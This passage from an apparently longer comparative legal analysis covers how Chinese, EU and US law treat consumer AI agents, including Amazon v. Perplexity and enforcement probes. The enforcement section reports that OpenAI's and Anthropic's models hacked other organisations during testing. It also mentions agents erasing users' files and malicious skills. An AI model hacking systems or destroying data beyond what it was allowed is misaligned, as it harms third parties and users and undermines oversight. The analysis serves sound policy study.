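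Naming the user goes further than the wording of Article 50, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a company could refuse and wait for a ruling from the Court of Justice. It might have a good reason, since a person who has an agent ask several clinics about a treatment may not want to give their name to all of them. The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves to their own users at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, but it doesn't require agents to seek authorisation.

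Providers must also mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Products on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. OpenAI launched Dots in September, so Dots would have no grace period in the EU unless OpenAI could show it is only a new function of an older product. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

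In the EU, an agent's supervisor depends on whose model the agent uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI within the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, including those of a start-up that rents a model. This resembles China's split between filing and registration, except that the AI Office examines an ordinary agent only after its release.

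The GDPR gives a provider more flexibility than Chinese law in handling other people's messages. Article 6 lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" if the other person's interests and rights don't outweigh them. China's Personal Information Protection Law has no such ground, so the provider of a screen-reading agent has trouble justifying the capture of a friend's message about a divorce. In the EU, the provider could argue that it needs to process the message briefly to do what the user asked. It would still have to collect as little data as possible, and the argument fails for health data, which needs explicit consent or another specific exception. Chinese law also classes financial account information, such as bank balances, as sensitive, while the GDPR doesn't. Fines for serious breaches reach €20 million or 4 percent of turnover under the GDPR, and up to 5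 percent of turnover in China.

### Compensation and security in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even if the customer uses it over the internet. A maker is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not at fault, and can't exclude that liability in its terms. Chinese courts would probably require proof of fault for an agent sold as a service.

The directive also covers the destruction of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. A family could therefore claim if a defective agent erased its photographs, but the consultant who lost the client reports would instead have to rely on national contract law or prove fault, as in China. The family might still recover little, because the directive covers financial losses, such as the cost of restoring the files, and leaves compensation for sentimental value to national law.

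A court can help claimants by ordering the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Chinese courts can draw a similar inference.

The new directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. OpenAI and Meta launched their agents before then, so they could argue that the 1985 directive still governs those agents. That argument weakens once a company substantially changes its agent, which is likely to happen often.

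The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to a network. If an agent is a phone app that depends on its maker's servers, the Act covers both the app and those servers. An agent that runs entirely in a web page usually falls outside the Act because it is a service. Other EU rules on network security cover large cloud hosts.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required makers to give a first warning within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send fuller details within 72 hours. China allows two days but also requires reports of vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. From December 2027, the EU will also require makers to ship products with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Those rules would make it hard for a company to sell a desktop agent and abandon it within a year,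 as Tencent is about to do with QClaw.

### Cases B and C in the EU

The student who publishes a free invoice skill has almost no duties under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines exempt free and open-source components that aren't AI systems themselves, and a page of instructions for someone else's agent seems to fall under that exemption. As in China, the student's position changes if the skill sends invoices to a model that the student runs.

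A skill marketplace is an online platform under the Digital Services Act, because it stores material from users and shows it to the public. It must let anyone report illegal content, act on the reports, and give its reasons when it removes a skill. "Illegal content" means any information that breaks EU or national law, so nobody has to decide whether a malicious text file counts as software, a question that Chinese app distribution rules leave open.

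The EU requires marketplaces to do less in advance than China does. A platform doesn't have to search everything it carries, and it generally isn't liable for a malicious skill until it knows about it. It must collect the identities of businesses that sell to consumers, but a hobbyist who publishes a free skill can stay anonymous. Small companies are exempt from many of these duties. The Chinese approach does more to deter attackers, but the EU's protects developers who have lawful reasons to stay anonymous.

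The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, which would leave out the many skills that are only text. Even a skill that contains code falls outside the Act if its author gives it away and earns nothing from it.

In case C, a family running OpenClaw on a laptop has no obligations under the AI Act or the GDPR, because the AI Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal activities and the GDPR has a similar exemption for households. The new product liability rules don't protect the family, because they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

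The foundation behind OpenClaw may still have duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, the act will require "open-source software stewards" to have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report actively exploited flaws. Stewards are organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Authorities can't fine them. These duties are modest, but they are more than the family gets under Chinese law.

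### Federal and state law in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. If OpenAI advertised that Dots always asked before buying, and Dots didn't always ask, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have a fairly easy case.

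If an agent deletes files without warning, the harder question is whether the practice is unfair. The FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. The company would reply that users can keep backups and that constant requests for confirmation would make the agent useless. This test suits an agent's mistakes much better than China's generative AI measures do, because it covers any kind of harm, not only content.

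The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It first obtains an order, and a company that violates the order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Many Chinese rules follow a similar sequence.

In 2025 the FTC finalised an order under Section 5 against the web host GoDaddy over weak security and misleading claims about that security. The order required a security programme but no payment. A company that rents out servers with OpenClaw already installed and its control page open to the internet would face a similar risk of FTC action, especially if it advertised the service as safe.

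States add more specific duties. California bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Its privacy law treats the contents of emails and texts as sensitive when the company isn't the intended recipient, and gives people some control over how they are used. Since January 2026, the state has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. By contrast, Chinese courts may still weigh an agent's autonomy in the company's favour.

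The consultant would still struggle to recover the loss in an American court. Consumer software contracts often cap the seller's liability and require private arbitration, and tort law in most states restricts claims for purely financial loss from a faulty product. An agent's shopping mistakes are also harder to undo in the United States. Federal law recognises contracts that software makes for a person, but gives no general right to cancel an online purchase. EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days, and Chinese consumers within seven.

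US law requires less of skill marketplaces than Chinese or EU law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others post there, and a marketplace could invoke it if sued over a harmful skill that a user installed. Section 230 doesn't cover the marketplace's own claims, so the FTC could act against one that calls its skills "verified" without checking them.

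Section 230 doesn't protect the author of a malicious skill. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers people who intentionally cause damage by sending "a program, information, code, or command", which is broad enough to cover a skill written in plain text. The honest student with the invoice skill would at most face an ordinary negligence claim. The family in case C has the weakest position, because no American law requires anyone to maintain free software for them and the FTC has limited power over non-profit organisations.

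### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important American decision on consumer agents came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that shops for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged in its complaint that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms.

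The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court held that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed this decision, finding that users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that the law applies to persons, that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that users direct it through their own computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The EFF, an American digital rights group, had made this argument in a brief that the court praised. The judges also worried that Amazon's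 theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

The judges had to distinguish the case from the same court's 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had used Facebook members' accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. They thought Perplexity differed because, on the evidence before them, users, rather than Perplexity, reached Amazon's servers.

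This distinction matters for Dots and other hosted agents, because a company whose own servers sign in to a shop for a customer looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises agent operators to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' sites. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage agents that work through users' browsers and devices. American access law therefore favours agents on the user's machine, while Chinese subsidies and security warnings favour agents on the servers of domestic companies.

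The court limited its ruling to the hacking laws and the facts it had. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, sees two difficulties. An agent's provider may become the legally responsible party if it helps its users too much, and nobody yet knows where that limit is. Amazon might also sue its own customers, which seems commercially unattractive, though it could easily suspend their accounts.

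The appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which the court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The case has returned to the district court, so this is an early ruling on one set of claims.

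### Who can keep a rival's agent out?

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to give Comet access, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it, as WeChat did when it logged out users of ByteDance's phone agent. Among China, the EU and the United States, only the EU has ordered large platforms to open to rivals' AI assistants.

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, leaving only its own assistant there. It readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban, and on 9 June ordered Meta to restore free access until its investigation ends, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. This was the second time the Commission had imposed interim measures in a competition case since it gained the power in 2004. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to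 10 percent of its turnover. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and announced an appeal.

On 16 July the Commission also ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android's functions as its own. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the act doesn't clearly categorise agents, so the Commission has to regulate them through older categories such as operating systems.

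The WhatsApp order concerns assistants that people chat with inside WhatsApp, and doesn't let a stranger's agent read a user's private messages. Even so, the Commission's approach is nearly the opposite of MIIT's November notice, under which app developers declare whether agents may call their apps. A Chinese platform can simply refuse, while Meta had to defend its refusal. The Chinese system gives banks more protection from unreliable agents, but the EU's does more to prevent a few companies from reserving their apps for their own agents.

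### The proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main feature | Effect on a personal agent |
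|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Indirect, through evaluation of the model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could delay the model behind the agent |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Could help outsiders whom an agent harms |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing agents that act wrongly, but its liability rule protects only third parties. If a runaway agent disabled a shop's website, the shop might have a claim, but the consultant probably would not, having lost files as a customer rather than a third party. None of the three main features addresses skill marketplaces or home users. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, they would not affect agents before 2028.

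The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in one respect be stricter than Chinese filing, which for algorithms is formally a notification. The American proposals are about dangerous capabilities, while Chinese filing is largely about content.

### Enforcement compared

European data protection authorities reacted to OpenClaw at about the same time as China. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch authority warned people against OpenClaw and similar agents because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers, according to the trade publication PPC Land. MIIT had issued its first warning a week earlier. The Spanish authority also published guidance on agents and personal data that month, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as the first text this detailed from a European regulator. Like most of the Chinese guides, it advises companies and adds no new duties.

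Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many American technology companies, including Meta and OpenAI, because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In September it said it expected more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, the commission says it has been in talks with several global companies about agents and model training. Such talks can change a product without any penalty, much like the Shanghai regulator's meetings with platforms.

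The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It already had a case to consider, because Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that OpenAI's models had hacked another company and that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office at the time.

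*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office was investigating both companies by October, though lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. They probably disagreed because the Act excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal proceedings could begin that month. The incidents involved agents that developers were testing, so the case may have little to do with what Dots does for a subscriber.

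The FTC is investigating the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but doesn't establish that it broke the law.

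| | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in 2026 | Warnings from February, penalties over AI services throughout the year | Warnings from February, AI Office powers from August | FTC inquiry from the summer |
| Main targets | Labels, harmful content, missing assessments, personal data | Large platforms and model developers | Model developers; one shopping agent in a private suit |
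| Publicity | Selected cases, often without full names | Private talks, then published decisions | Public court files, largely confidential investigations |
| Strongest measure | Removal of products | Orders to admit rival assistants | Injunction against Perplexity, since lifted |

No public fine over a personal agent's conduct is known in China, the EU or the United States. China has penalised far more AI services than the other two, though for other violations. The FTC and the EU's AI Office have chosen fewer and larger targets, and their cases will probably take much longer.

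The systems also differ in what the public learns. Under the July amendment, the AI Office must publish its decisions on the agents and other systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty. The CAC partly masks its notices, so customers may not learn which product to avoid, though competitors can still see what officials dislike.

### What moves the regulators

In the United States, companies' lawsuits influence the law more than any regulator's plan does. Amazon sued to protect its shop, and the result decided whether millions of people could use a shopping agent without breaking a hacking law. This leaves gaps, because judges rule only on the questions that parties with enough money bring to them, and nobody has had as strong a reason to sue over the consultant's lost reports.

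Enforcement in the United States also depends on elections. Voters choose the attorney general in most states, and these officials can sue companies under state consumer law. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners and in 2025 dismissed its two Democratic members. Regulators might therefore investigate a seller of agents under one administration but not investigate the same conduct under the next. China's regulators don't go through such changes of government, though their priorities still shift with each enforcement campaign.

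In the EU, industry pressure has mainly affected the timetable. The July amendment attributes the postponement to late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". EU lawmakers set dates that the preparations couldn't meet, which supports the Chinese commentators who think a general AI law would be too rigid. But the transparency duties began on time, and the Commission has issued guidance on how they apply to agents without waiting for a new law.

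Individuals have more ways to start a case in the EU than in China. EU users can complain to a data protection authority, which must deal with the complaint, and approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group. American users can bring class actions unless they have agreed to arbitration, as many have. Chinese users can also sue or complain, but officials there mostly choose for themselves whom to investigate.

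Companies also have different ways to resist. Meta can appeal against the WhatsApp order, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the AI Office's fines. Perplexity got an injunction overturned within five months. A Chinese company can challenge a formal penalty in court, but much of the pressure on it comes in meetings that produce no decision it can challenge.
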